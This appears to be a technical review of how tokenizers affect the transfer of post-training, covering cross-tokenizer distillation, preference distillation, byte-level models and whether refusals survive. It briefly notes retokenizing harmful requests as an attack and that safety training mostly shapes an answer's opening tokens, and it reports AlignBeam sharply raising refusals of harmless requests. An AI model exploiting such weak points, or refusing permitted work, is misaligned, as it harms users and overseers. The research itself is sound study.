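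Altıntaş and colleagues tested the models on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They started from simple questions that most of the models could answer, such as the capital of France, and had native speakers alter them in realistic ways, such as typing Turkish on an English keyboard or adding optional vowel marks to Farsi. The choice of tokenizer clearly affected how well the models handled the altered questions, and noisy text hurt performance more in the other languages than in English. So tokenization can cause differences in behaviour between languages even when the data mixture is the same.

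Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text differed. That many tokens cover about 471 gigabytes of text with Gemma 2's tokenizer but only 278 with that of Comma, another open model. A tokenizer that splits Farsi into more tokens therefore gives its model less Farsi to learn from. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four more models on equal amounts of text to check whether fixing the number of tokens was a sound choice.

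None of this tests safety, because the TokSuite models have had no alignment training and the questions involve no harmful requests. But the models are public, so researchers could give them all the same English safety training and compare how often they refuse in Turkish and Farsi. The best models to start with would be the four trained on equal amounts of text, because any difference in their refusals couldn't arise because one was trained on more Turkish or Farsi than another.

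## Does alignment carry over to a model with a different tokenizer?

Developers sometimes need to move a model's trained behaviour from one vocabulary to another. In tokenizer transfer, they give an existing model a new tokenizer, often because the old one splits some language too finely. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita et al., 2024) reports that Qwen2.5 takes about 3.5 times as many steps to process Amharic with its standard vocabulary as it does with added Amharic tokens. In cross-tokenizer distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model that has a different tokenizer, usually because the two come from different model families.

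Alignment could be lost when a model is given a new tokenizer or when a student model with a different tokenizer learns from its predictions. A new tokenizer requires new input and output vectors, so anything alignment training stored in the old ones is lost. A student keeps its own vectors, but it learns only from the parts of the teacher's predictions that a program can translate into its vocabulary.

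### Giving a model new tokens

*Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) introduced a way to replace a model's tokenizer without retraining the model. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces parameters for another network. For each new token, the method splits the token's text with the old tokenizer and looks up the old embeddings of the pieces. The hypernetwork then combines these embeddings into an input embedding and an output vector for the new token.

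*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) treats tokenizer transfer as distillation from a model with its old tokenizer (the teacher) to a copy with the new one (the student). Training pushes the student to give each stretch of text the same probability as the teacher. If this worked perfectly, the two models would be equally likely to write any given refusal, even if they split it into different tokens.

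### Where two tokenizers disagree

Both kinds of transfer require comparing predictions for tokens that don't line up. Suppose a student and a teacher split "HAVING 120 cats" as follows.

| Text | Student's tokens | Teacher's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HAVING | H / AVING | HAV / ING |
| ␣ | ␣ | ␣ |
| 120 | 120 | 1 / 2 / 0 |
| ␣cats | ␣cats | ␣cats |

Each row ends where both tokenizers have a boundary. A program finds these shared boundaries by reading both token sequences and always advancing the one that has covered less text, until both have covered the same amount. The tokens between one shared boundary and the next form a group. Two of the groups here contain the same single token in both tokenizations, so the models' predictions for them are easy to compare.

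"HAVING" is harder because the teacher's and student's tokens overlap only partly. Suppose the teacher gives HAV a log-probability of −3.4 and ING −0.2. The total for the group is −3.6, but these two numbers don't determine how much of it belongs to the student's H and how much to AVING.

Even the totals aren't strictly comparable, because a token sequence can carry information about what comes next. In an example from *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, a model has just written "Hello" and "Worl". If its vocabulary contains "World", the next letter is almost certainly not "d", because the canonical tokenization would have used the longer token. A sequence of single-letter tokens doesn't carry this information. The paper's method corrects for the difference by multiplying a group's probability by the probability that a space or another word boundary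 follows, much like counting the space as part of the word in the earlier example of "car".

### Sharing out the teacher's prediction

Many recent methods use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores it. If the tokenizers match, each token's advantage is

A = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token),

so training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does. The methods differ in what they do when the tokens don't match.

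He, Lei and colleagues (2026) use only exact matches in *SimpleOPD*. For any other token, they replace the teacher's log-probability with the student's own, which makes the advantage zero. In the example, only the space and "␣cats" receive a signal. Even so, with a teacher called SU-01, Intern-S2-Preview's score on ProofBench, a test of written proofs, rose from 21.7 to 44.5. Gemma 4 improved from 25.5 to 34.2 on the same test but lost 1.3 points on AnswerBench, which checks final answers. He and colleagues suggest that Gemma gained less because its tokenizer is less like the teacher's, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

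*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds up the teacher's log-probabilities over each group and divides the total among the student's tokens in proportion to the student's own log-probabilities. If the student gives H a log-probability of −4.0 and AVING −0.8, its total is −4.8. A teacher total of −3.6 is three quarters of that, so the targets are −3.0 and −0.6. Subtracting the student's log-probabilities from these targets gives advantages of +1.0 and +0.2.

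The total advantage of 1.2 is right, but dividing it proportionally is a guess. The teacher's full set of predictions provides better information than its scores for HAV and ING alone. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) uses these predictions by assigning each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that it begins with. HAV counts towards H if the student has neither HA nor HAV. Suppose all the teacher tokens that count towards H have a combined probability of 0.10, or a log-probability of −2.3. That leaves −1.3 of the teacher's total log-probability for AVING, so the advantages become +1.7 for H and −0.5 for AVING. Proportional division would have raised the probability of AVING, whereas this negative advantage lowers it.

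*CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities of pieces of text that both models can score. For "120", which the teacher writes as three tokens, it keeps the 1 and 2 fixed and varies the last digit. This gives ten events, "120" to "129", each of which the student can write as a single token. An eleventh event covers everything else, so each model's probabilities add up to one. When both models use several tokens, as with "HAVING", *CSD* uses only two events, the observed text and everything else. Approximate likelihood matching, an older method, does this for every group of tokens. In tests with students of about 1 billion parameters, *CSD* beat the older method by 1.3 to 3.3 points on average. But its loss is divided by the number of token groups in the batch, which depends on both tokenizers.

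Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, use bytes as the common unit. They estimate the teacher's probability for each next byte by adding up the probabilities of the token sequences that could produce it. To train the student to match these predictions, they add ten output layers, one for each of the next ten bytes. They remove these layers after training.

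| Method | HAVING | 120 | ␣cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleOPD | No teacher signal | No teacher signal | The two scores for the token |
| Niu and colleagues | Teacher's total, divided between H and AVING | Teacher's total, assigned to 120 | The two scores for the token |
| CSD | "HAVING" or anything else | "120" to "129" or anything else | Each token in both vocabularies, or anything else |
| Byte-level distillation | Six byte predictions | Three byte predictions | Five byte predictions |

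A byte-level loss can still depend on the tokenizer. Singh and colleagues average over the bytes in each student token, then over the tokens, so a byte in a two-byte token has four times the weight of a byte in an eight-byte token. They also use only ten output layers, so the loss leaves out any bytes after a token's tenth.

*Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) gives a method for exact translation that needs little compute when the student's vocabulary is a subset of the teacher's. For other pairs of vocabularies, the options are an exact method that takes much more time and memory or a faster approximation.

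### A mask that nobody chose

Ignoring unmatched tokens amounts to masking them, and the mask depends on where the two tokenizers agree, not on the text alone. The student gets no signal for "120" because the teacher splits numbers into digits, but it would get one from a teacher that doesn't.

In *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much text such a mask removes and whether restoring it helps. They trained three students on mathematics and code. The second column below shows the tokens the two vocabularies share, as a percentage of all the tokens in either one.

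| Teacher → student | Shared vocabulary | Student's tokens with an exact match | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → Llama 3.2 3B | 64.3% | 93.6% | 27.0% | 32.9% |
| Granite 4.1 8B → Phi-4-mini | 39.5% | 97.0% | 36.6% | 42.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B → Qwen2.5 7B | 64.9% | 85.6% | 29.6% | 47.4% |

Vocabulary overlap is a poor predictor of the size of the mask. The pair of models with the least overlap had the most exact matches, because frequent tokens make up most of the text and both models tend to have them.

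Hou and colleagues then added a loss on the unmatched groups, equal to the squared difference between the two models' total log-probabilities. They tried six weights for this loss with each pair of models, and accuracy fell in all 18 cases, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The gradients from the unmatched groups had little in common with those from the exact matches, and sometimes pointed the other way. They also grew relative to those from the exact matches as training went on.

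One likely reason is that unmatched groups give the student a poorer signal. At an exact match, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the whole shared vocabulary, but in an unmatched group it learns from a single number about the text it wrote. So the experiment is good evidence against this loss, but weak evidence against richer ones such as CSD's, which it didn't include. It did include SimCT, the method from the earlier comparison of tokens and bytes, which also uses multi-token units. SimCT scored 0.8 to 1.3 points below training on exact matches alone.

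Alignment depends on which tokens the mask removes as well as how many. A mask that removes 3% to 14% of tokens could do little harm to a mathematical solution but still remove the drug name that makes another answer dangerous. Tokenizers probably differ most on rare names, numbers and languages other than English. The coverage figures come from mathematics and code, so they could be too high for a conversation in Somali.

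### Teaching preferences across tokenizers

Most of these methods transfer general ability. Nguyen, Phi and colleagues (2026), in *CTPD*, developed one for preferences, called cross-tokenizer preference distillation. It combines the span-based comparison with TIS-DPO, the method that weights tokens by comparing a good model with a bad one. Training goes as follows:

1. Fine-tune the teacher and the student on ordinary instructions.
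2. Make a good and a bad copy of the teacher, as in TIS-DPO.
3. Divide each answer into spans at the character positions where both tokenizers have a boundary.
4. For each span s, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model.
5. Give each span a weight based on how much more probable it is under the good copy than under the bad one.
6. Train the student with a weighted DPO loss that uses the fine-tuned teacher as the reference model.

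The weights follow TIS-DPO's formula and limits, but compare the probabilities of whole spans instead of single tokens. With wₖ as the weight of span k, the score of an answer and the loss for a pair are

r(q, y) = Σ wₖ log [P(sₖ | q, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁) ÷ P_teacher(sₖ | q, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)],

loss = −log σ( β [r(q, y⁺) − r(q, y⁻)] ),

with β = 0.1.

Ordinary DPO uses a copy of the student as the reference, so every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5 at the first step. With a teacher as the reference, the weight depends on the teacher's log-probabilities for the two answers. If the student gives both answers the same probability and all the span weights are 1, the pair's weight is σ(1) = 0.73 when the teacher's log-probability is 10 higher for the chosen answer, and 0.27 when it is 10 higher for the rejected answer. The student therefore learns less from pairs where the teacher's ranking differs from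 the annotators', which helps if the annotators' ranking is wrong but not if the teacher's is.

Nguyen and colleagues justify the span weights by imagining an ideal dataset in which every span has the same expected reward, then reweighting the real data to resemble it. They call the last step, putting the reweighted scores into the DPO loss, a heuristic.

Spans remove some of TIS-DPO's dependence on segmentation. If a number with a log-ratio of 2, like the word in the earlier example, is a single span, its weight is about 4.5 however many tokens each model uses for it. But the spans depend on the pair of tokenizers. If both split "120" into digits, it becomes three spans, each with a weight of about 1.9 if the log-ratio is divided equally among them. A new tokenizer for either model can therefore change the weights, so the loss doesn't have value invariance.

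Two students learned from about 63,000 preference pairs. The table gives their average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness.

| Training | Qwen2.5 14B → Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B → Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 40.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.5 | 41.4 |
| Best older distillation method | 64.6 | 41.4 |
| DPO | 65.6 | 41.7 |
| TIS-DPO | 66.2 | 42.6 |
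| CTPD | 67.4 | 43.3 |

The larger student's biggest gain from using CTPD instead of TIS-DPO was on GSM8K, where it scored 57.5% rather than 54.3%. The paper gives a standard error of 0.13 points for the 57.5% score, but with 1,319 questions it should be about 1.4, so the gain is less certain than it looks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the student scored 55.2 with CTPD, 53.9 with TIS-DPO and 45.2 before any training.

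Nguyen and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time with the larger student.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 67.4 |
| Weights from good and bad copies of the student | 65.9 |
| Weights divided by span length | 65.5 |
| Student as the reference model | 65.3 |
| Weights from comparing the fine-tuned teacher and student | 64.5 |
| Random weights between −1 and 1 | 54.8 |

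The method seems to need the teacher both as the reference and for computing the weights. It scored below TIS-DPO, which uses no teacher, when the student was the reference or when the weights came from copies of the student. The random weights are a poor comparison, as they were for TIS-DPO, because about half of them are negative.

The results show that a student can benefit from the preferences of a teacher with a different tokenizer. None of the six tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so whether the student would also inherit the teacher's refusals is untested.

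### What survives a new tokenizer

Singh and colleagues replaced the tokenizer of the instruction-trained Llama 3.2 3B with Qwen2's and compared several ways of retraining the model on the same set of instructions and answers. The table includes MinED, which matches old and new tokens by similarity in spelling.

| Retraining | MMLU (knowledge) | BoolQ (reading) | IFEval (following instructions) |
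|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.5 | 78.4 | 66.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 57.1 | 76.5 | 26.7 |
| Byte-level distillation | 58.3 | 77.3 | 30.6 |
| Approximate likelihood matching plus fine-tuning | 58.9 | 79.4 | 58.5 |
| MinED | 58.2 | 78.7 | 62.8 |

With byte-level distillation, the model kept nearly all of its knowledge but lost more than half of its score for following instructions. Singh and colleagues conclude that matching bytes doesn't preserve this kind of structured behaviour well enough. Judging by the method's design, a more specific cause may be that the teacher's signal reaches the student through temporary byte layers, which the researchers then remove. The layer that chooses tokens in the finished model learns only from the example answers, as in supervised fine-tuning, and byte-level distillation and supervised fine-tuning score similarly on IFEval. MinED and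 approximate likelihood matching apply the teacher's signal directly to the token predictions, and they preserve most of the ability to follow instructions.

Changing a model's tokenizer can erase what the model learned after pretraining with little effect on its knowledge test scores, though it doesn't always. Models also learn to refuse requests in that later training, so refusals could disappear in the same way. No published study seems to have measured how often a model refuses harmful requests before and after a full change of tokenizer.

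The closest evidence comes from Yamaguchi and colleagues, who extended vocabularies rather than replacing them. They adapted chat models to seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil, without any examples of conversations in those languages. Their method, ElChat, works in four steps:

1. Add 10,000 tokens for the new language, and start each one's vectors at the average of the vectors for its old pieces.
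2. Train the input and output vectors and the outermost layers on ordinary text in that language.
3. Blend each layer with the same layer of the original chat model, leaving out the input and output vectors.
4. Copy back the original vectors for the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation.

The last two steps are there because training on ordinary text can make the model forget how to behave in a chat. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that the adapted models consistently did better than the original chat models on translated versions of three safety tests: TruthfulQA and two datasets about hateful language, ToxiGen and ImplicitHate. This is encouraging, but none of these tests measures whether the model declines harmful requests. The models also kept all their old tokens, so they could still write any refusal they had learned in English using the same tokens.

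Safety labels are easier to transfer between models with different tokenizers when they are attached to text rather than to tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains moderation models, which check the messages of users and other models, to predict from an unfinished answer whether it will become harmful. Student models with different tokenizers learned well from these predictions when checking answers, but their results were less consistent when checking users' requests. The smallest student, with 0.3 billion parameters, did worst on requests, but a model that small might struggle with any tokenizer.

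### Borrowing refusals from another model

A model can also use another model's refusals without any training. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) do this with AlignBeam, a method for models that have lost their safety training through later fine-tuning or never had any. A small safety-trained model, the anchor, helps to choose the first few tokens of each answer:

1. Both models read the request, and the program takes the anchor's 50 most probable next tokens.
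2. It decodes each of these to text and encodes the text with the main model's tokenizer.
3. If the result is a single token, its score is α times the anchor's probability plus 1 − α times the main model's. If it is several tokens, the program drops it.
4. The program keeps the three best first tokens and extends each in the same way, up to six tokens by default.
5. The main model finishes the three answers alone, and a small judge model picks the safest.

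Step 3 is another mask that depends on the pair of tokenizers. For models from different families, it drops about 12% of the anchor's tokens. The main model's own choices are also excluded unless they match one of the 50 candidates.

Most of the effect comes from the first three tokens. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 17.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Generating several answers without mixing any tokens raised this to 30.4%, and mixing three tokens raised it to 92.7%. Mixing six or more tokens added only about 4 points on AdvBench and HarmBench combined. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the opening of an answer. A mathematics model needed 20 mixed tokens, because with six it began with a refusal and then answered the harmful request.

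AlignBeam also makes models refuse more harmless requests. Chawla and colleagues report that Llama's unnecessary refusals rose from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous. The table compares AlignBeam with a simpler method, which starts every answer with a fixed opening.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful requests refused, AdvBench | Harmful requests refused, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests refused, JailbreakBench |
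|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Fixed opening | 97.7% | 82.0% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| AlignBeam | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% | 26.0% |

The fixed opening gives almost the same results as AlignBeam. Any tokenizer can encode this text, so it doesn't require translating one model's predictions into another's vocabulary. AlignBeam refuses slightly fewer harmless requests, but unlike the fixed opening, it also uses three candidate answers and a judge, so it is hard to tell how much the anchor's detailed predictions add.

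The anchor's safety training accounts for only part of the gain. With an anchor that had no alignment training, refusals of harmful requests still rose by 25 to 52 points, and the aligned anchor added about 25 more. The unaligned anchor may have raised refusals because some base models already refuse many harmful requests. Qwen3-8B-Base, from the same company as the anchor, refused 92% of AdvBench requests on its own.

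AlignBeam was much less effective against WildJailbreak, which hides harmful requests in longer stories. Llama's refusal rate rose only from 13.3% to 19.7%, and a finance model's fell from 42.7% to 33.2%. Chawla and colleagues say the rate fell because the finance model now declines in words that their count of standard refusal phrases misses. But a separate judge model also rated slightly fewer of the finance model's answers correct, 41.4% compared with 43.2% before.

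All these tests were in English. In a language that the tokenizer splits into smaller pieces, such as Somali, AlignBeam would probably need to mix more tokens before the refusal was clear, and the program might drop more of the anchor's suggestions.

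## Do byte-level models remove the problem?

Some methods for linking two tokenizers use bytes as a common unit. A byte-level model reads and writes all text as bytes, so its vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes plus a few special symbols, such as the markers for turns in a chat. UTF-8, the usual standard for storing text, encodes each string of characters as exactly one sequence of bytes.

In a byte-level model, each text has only one encoding, so its probability is the probability of a single sequence. Summed losses such as DPO therefore use the text's exact probability instead of an approximation. Re-encoding an agent's output returns the bytes it wrote. No byte spans the boundary between a prompt and an answer, so a loss mask can always cover exactly the intended text. An attacker also can't retokenize a harmful request, as Wolf and colleagues did with token-based models.

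Text that looks the same can still differ in its bytes. Unicode can represent "é" as one character, which takes two bytes, or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, which together take three. Anyone can paste either version into a chat window, but they can't enter a retokenized request that way.

Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bolmo* that byte-level models aren't really "tokenizer-free", because UTF-8 is itself a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 256.

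### What the model predicts and what it computes on

The main drawback of using bytes is longer sequences. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted Qwen3.8-27B into a plain byte-level model. The original tokenizer averages 4.35 bytes per token on English. The converted model takes about as many steps per second as the original, but it writes English at a fifth of the speed, and it needs 29.6 seconds instead of 4.5 to read 65,536 bytes of Chinese.

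Most byte-level designs save time by grouping bytes into patches:

1. A small encoder reads the bytes and produces a vector for each one.
2. A boundary rule divides the bytes into patches.
3. A large network, which holds most of the parameters, processes one vector per patch.
4. A small decoder combines the results with the byte vectors and predicts the next byte.

The designs differ mainly in step 2. BLT, the Byte Latent Transformer, uses a separate small model and places boundaries where that model is unsure of the next byte. H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns its boundaries along with everything else. It compares learned projections of each byte's vector and the previous byte's,

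boundary score = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity),

and starts a new patch where the score is at least 0.5. Its patches average 4.5 to 5 bytes, about the same as an English token.

Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3 7B into Bolmo, which has a boundary predictor trained to copy the original tokenizer. The predictor looks one byte ahead because tokenizers also use later text to place boundaries. For example, a tokenizer may put a boundary after "Wor" in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!".

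| Model | Predicts | Large network processes | What sets the boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based model | Tokens | Tokens | A tokenizer, fixed before training |
| Plain byte-level model | Bytes | Bytes | UTF-8 |
| BLT | Bytes | Patches | A separate model's uncertainty |
| H-Net | Bytes | Patches | The model itself, through training |
| Bolmo | Bytes, with or without a boundary mark | Patches | A predictor that copies a tokenizer |

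Training losses use the units that the model predicts. If the patch boundaries moved but each text kept the same probability, a loss on bytes would keep its value, even if it divided by length, so value invariance holds. But the patches still affect how the network computes its predictions, so moving them could change what a training step does, and update invariance isn't guaranteed.

Bolmo is a partial exception. When generating text, it can't use the next byte to place patch boundaries, so it predicts each byte together with whether a patch ends there. This gives it 512 output symbols instead of 256. A text of n bytes can then correspond to as many as 2ⁿ symbol sequences, so its probability is again a sum over sequences. Part of the loss also trains the model to put boundaries in particular places.

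Bolmo also uses one rule for patch boundaries in text it reads and another for text it writes. When an agent reads back its own output, the boundaries could differ from those used when writing it. Training software might then have to store the patch boundaries as well as the bytes, much as it now stores sampled tokens.

### One refusal in two scripts

UTF-8 uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Greek or Cyrillic one, and three for most characters in Indian and East Asian scripts. The table shows a short refusal in English and Hindi. The last column is based on an assumed model log-probability of −12 for each sentence.

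| Refusal | Characters | Bytes | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| I cannot help with this. | 24 | 24 | 0.50 |
| मैं इसमें मदद नहीं कर सकता। | 27 | 71 | 0.17 |

The two refusals have the same meaning, the same probability and nearly the same number of characters, but the Hindi one has three times as many bytes. In a loss that averages over each answer's bytes, a given change in log-probability counts a third as much in Hindi. Length-normalized DPO would have the same problem, while a summed loss would not.

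Bytes can be less fair than tokens. At the fertilities given earlier, the English sentence would take about 7 tokens and the Hindi one 10 to 12, a ratio of at most 1.8, compared with 3 in bytes. But text written in three-byte characters doesn't always take more bytes than English. The Chinese refusal 我帮不了这个忙。 has only eight characters, so it takes 24 bytes, the same as the English sentence.

Rules that protect the opening of a refusal also work unevenly across languages. Five English tokens hold about 22 bytes, enough for "I cannot help with thi". In the Hindi sentence, the word for "not" (नहीं) starts at byte 37, so a rule that covers only the first 22 bytes would miss it. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that encodings other than UTF-8 might treat scripts more evenly.

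### Reinforcement learning one byte at a time

Nobody seems to have published results from training a byte-level model with GRPO or a similar method, so the effects have to be worked out from the formulas. Each action would be a byte instead of a token, so an English answer would have about 4.5 times as many actions. This matters for methods that discount rewards by the number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward shrinks to 37% of its value over 100 steps, which is about 74 English words if each step is a token but only about 16 if each step is a byte.

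Many of the extra actions involve almost no choice. After "I can", the next byte largely decides whether the model refuses, because an "n" leads to "cannot" and a space ends the word at "can". Once the model has written the "n", the "o" and "t" are nearly certain. Their gradients are close to zero, but they still count towards the response length that GRPO divides by.

The effect of clipping depends on how the uncertainty is spread over the bytes. If the "n" has a probability of 0.4 and every byte after it is certain, GRPO's usual ratio limit of 1.2 stops the increase at 0.48, just as it would if "cannot" were one token with a probability of 0.4. If several bytes share the uncertainty, the word's probability can rise further before all of them are clipped, as it can when a word is split into several tokens.

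Chinese is probably closer to the second case. Zhang and colleagues describe the later bytes of a Chinese character as nearly deterministic, but this can't be true in general, because almost all common Chinese characters start with one of six bytes. When many characters could come next, most of the model's uncertainty has to be about the second and third bytes.

Rules that select tokens by probability, such as TAB-PO's threshold, would also need new settings, since single bytes are usually more probable than tokens. Zhang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with frequency penalties, which discourage a model from repeating tokens it has already used. After a few words, a byte-level model has used nearly every common byte, so the penalty lowers the probability of all of them and doesn't stop repeated phrases.

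### Moving post-training into a byte-level model

Bolmo offers a way to avoid training on bytes after pretraining. Minixhofer and colleagues kept the large network from Olmo 3, replaced the parts around it, and trained the result on 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. The layers of the large network still correspond one to one with Olmo's, so they could add what Olmo had learned in post-training:

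new layers = Bolmo's layers + (post-trained Olmo's layers − base Olmo's layers).

They tried this with a version of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning to follow instructions. Bolmo's score on IFEval rose from 31.1% to 67.4% without any further training, compared with 66.9% for the post-trained Olmo. Behaviour learned on tokens can therefore carry over to a model that reads and writes bytes.

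The method can't transfer changes to the token embeddings or output vectors, because Bolmo has no matching parts. It works only if the post-trained layers still function with the base model's vectors. Minixhofer and colleagues tested this on a range of token-based models by putting the base vectors back into the post-trained versions. Many models lost little performance, and those trained by reinforcement learning lost almost none, but some got substantially worse. A plausible reason is that some models learn the chat format's special tokens only in post-training, so resetting those tokens' vectors erases what the model learned about them.

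In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) tried on-policy distillation with a converted Llama 3.2 3B as the student and the instruction-trained original as the teacher. With 77,000 prompts, the student's MMLU score rose from 52.5 to 54.6, compared with 59.7 for the teacher. But at this stage the student took bytes as input and still produced tokens as output, so its vocabulary matched the teacher's. The experiment doesn't show how well the method works for a model that also outputs bytes.

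### Preference training on a 27-billion-parameter model

Zhang and colleagues used preference training on a model that writes bytes. They first cut Qwen3.8's vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, kept the rest of the network, and continued training on 4.77 gigabytes of text. The converted model closely matched the original in mathematics and coding, but scored 4 to 6 points lower on a Chinese exam and on following instructions without a reasoning step. It also repeated some sequence of eight units in 46% of its answers, compared with 6% for a commercial model on the same prompts.

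To reduce the repetition, they paired clean answers with repetitive ones and used length-normalized DPO, with length measured in bytes. They considered normalization necessary because the rejected answer was longer in 99% of pairs. The median length was 634 bytes for chosen answers and 4,918 for rejected ones.

| Training | Bad answers | GSM8K, 300 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 11.9% | 97.7% |
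| DPO alone | 7.7% | 80.7% |
| Fine-tuning on its own good answers, then DPO | | 92.7% |
| After a further round | 0.2% | |

DPO alone reduced repetition, but it lowered the mathematics score by 17 points and tripled the average length of answers. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers before DPO recovered most of the loss in mathematics. The final 0.2% looks better than it is, because the model had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning. Of 252 answers, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trace this to their rule of choosing the shortest correct answer, which favoured answers with no reasoning.

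Measuring length in bytes may also have contributed. The training run used β = 2 and a margin of 0.5, both within the range Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO with tokens. To reach that margin, the average log-ratio of the chosen answer has to exceed that of the rejected one by 0.25 per byte. If the gap came entirely from making the rejected answer less likely, the log-probability of a median-length answer would have to fall by about 1,230 nats. With four-byte tokens and the same settings, a quarter of that would be enough. Training therefore continues to change the probabilities of pairs that it would nearly have stopped changing if length were measured in tokens.

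Other failures arise because the byte-level model chooses about four bytes for every token the original model chose. When an early version always picked the most probable byte, 34 of its 198 responses on a science test reached the length limit without giving an answer. In about half of such responses the model was stuck in a loop, and in the rest it kept reconsidering. With random sampling, the model sometimes wrote the right first byte of a symbol and a wrong later one, which turned a multiplication sign into a geometric shape. It could also produce bytes that aren't valid text, so the team added a filter that blocks them.

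A test in 22 languages shows that a model can encode a script without being able to use it. The converted model copied a sentence correctly in all 22, but without reasoning it could translate and answer a simple question coherently in only 11, compared with 21 for the original. In Hindi, it said that the capital of India is "Hindi". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra training data, which was only in Chinese and English, rather than to the use of bytes. Refusals in the other languages could easily have been lost too, but the researchers didn't test this.

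### Reading byte probabilities from a token-based model

A token-based model can also produce byte predictions without retraining. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with an algorithm called ByteSampler. The paper starts from the problem of prompts that end inside a token. OLMo 2 1B assigns " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello", but assigns "ld" only 0.0005 after "Hello wor", because its training text always had " world" as one token.

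ByteSampler finds the next-byte probabilities as follows:

1. It lists the canonical token sequences that begin with the text so far, stopping each sequence at the token that reaches or passes the end of that text.
2. It computes the model's probability for each sequence.
3. It groups the sequences by the next byte after the text and adds up the probabilities in each group.

Suppose the text so far is "hypot" and there are three such sequences, which spell "hypothesis" (0.06), "hypothetical" (0.02) and "hypotenuse" (0.02). The next byte is "h" with probability 0.08 ÷ 0.10, or 80%, and "e" with probability 20%.

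ByteSampler's result is exact except that it leaves out the probability the model puts on non-canonical sequences. It needs little extra computation to complete a prompt, an average of 0.72 tokens' worth, because only the last few tokens are uncertain. Writing a whole answer byte by byte takes much more. On English text, OLMo 2 1B's loss was 0.87 bits per character with ByteSampler and 0.85 with ordinary token prediction. Encoding the unfinished text directly gave a loss of 6.94.

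Once several models predict bytes, it is possible to combine them even if their tokenizers differ. Hayase and colleagues used this to apply one model's post-training to another through proxy-tuning. For each possible next byte, they compute

new score = large base model's score + (small tuned model's score − small base model's score).

For example, suppose the large model gives the "n" of "cannot" a 10% chance after "I can". The small base model gives it 30%, and the small tuned model gives it 90%. Post-training multiplied the small model's odds of an "n" by 21. Applying the same factor to the large model's odds raises its probability of an "n" from 10% to 70%.

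Hayase and colleagues applied the difference between the instruction-trained and base versions of OLMo 2 1B to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Small tuned model | Llama with proxy-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| GSM8K | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| MMLU | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

The combined model equalled the small tuned model on AlpacaEval and did much better than either model on the other two tests. So the effects of post-training can transfer between models with different tokenizers as a change in next-byte predictions, without matching up tokens. But the change lasts only while all three models are running, and none of the tests measures refusals.

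### When training chooses the boundaries

A tokenizer's developers choose its boundaries for compression. H-Net's boundaries instead come from training on next-byte prediction, so the segmentation serves the same objective as the rest of the model. Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026), in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, make this link more direct by treating each boundary as an action:

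1. The model decides at random, with learned probabilities, whether to place a boundary at each byte.
2. It predicts the following bytes both from the full network and from its early layers alone.
3. The reward for the boundary is how much better the full network does, with distant bytes counting less.
4. Training makes boundaries with above-average rewards more likely.

A further loss keeps the model to about one boundary per five bytes, since it would otherwise put one after every byte and use far more computation. The model is therefore still trained to compress text, but it learns where to put the boundaries. With 147 million parameters, it learned to put them at spaces and line breaks. In code, it placed few in a standard licence notice that appears in many files.

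Its loss on web text was 1.297 bits per byte, compared with 1.299 for the same network with boundaries from byte-pair encoding and 1.386 for H-Net's method. Its learned boundaries performed about as well as the tokenizer's, at a scale far below that of current models.

Random boundaries also bring back a gap between the training loss and the probability of the text. Dauncey and Wattenhofer show that the average log-probability over boundary choices is at most the text's true log-probability, and that the two are equal only if the prediction is the same for every choice of boundaries the model might make.

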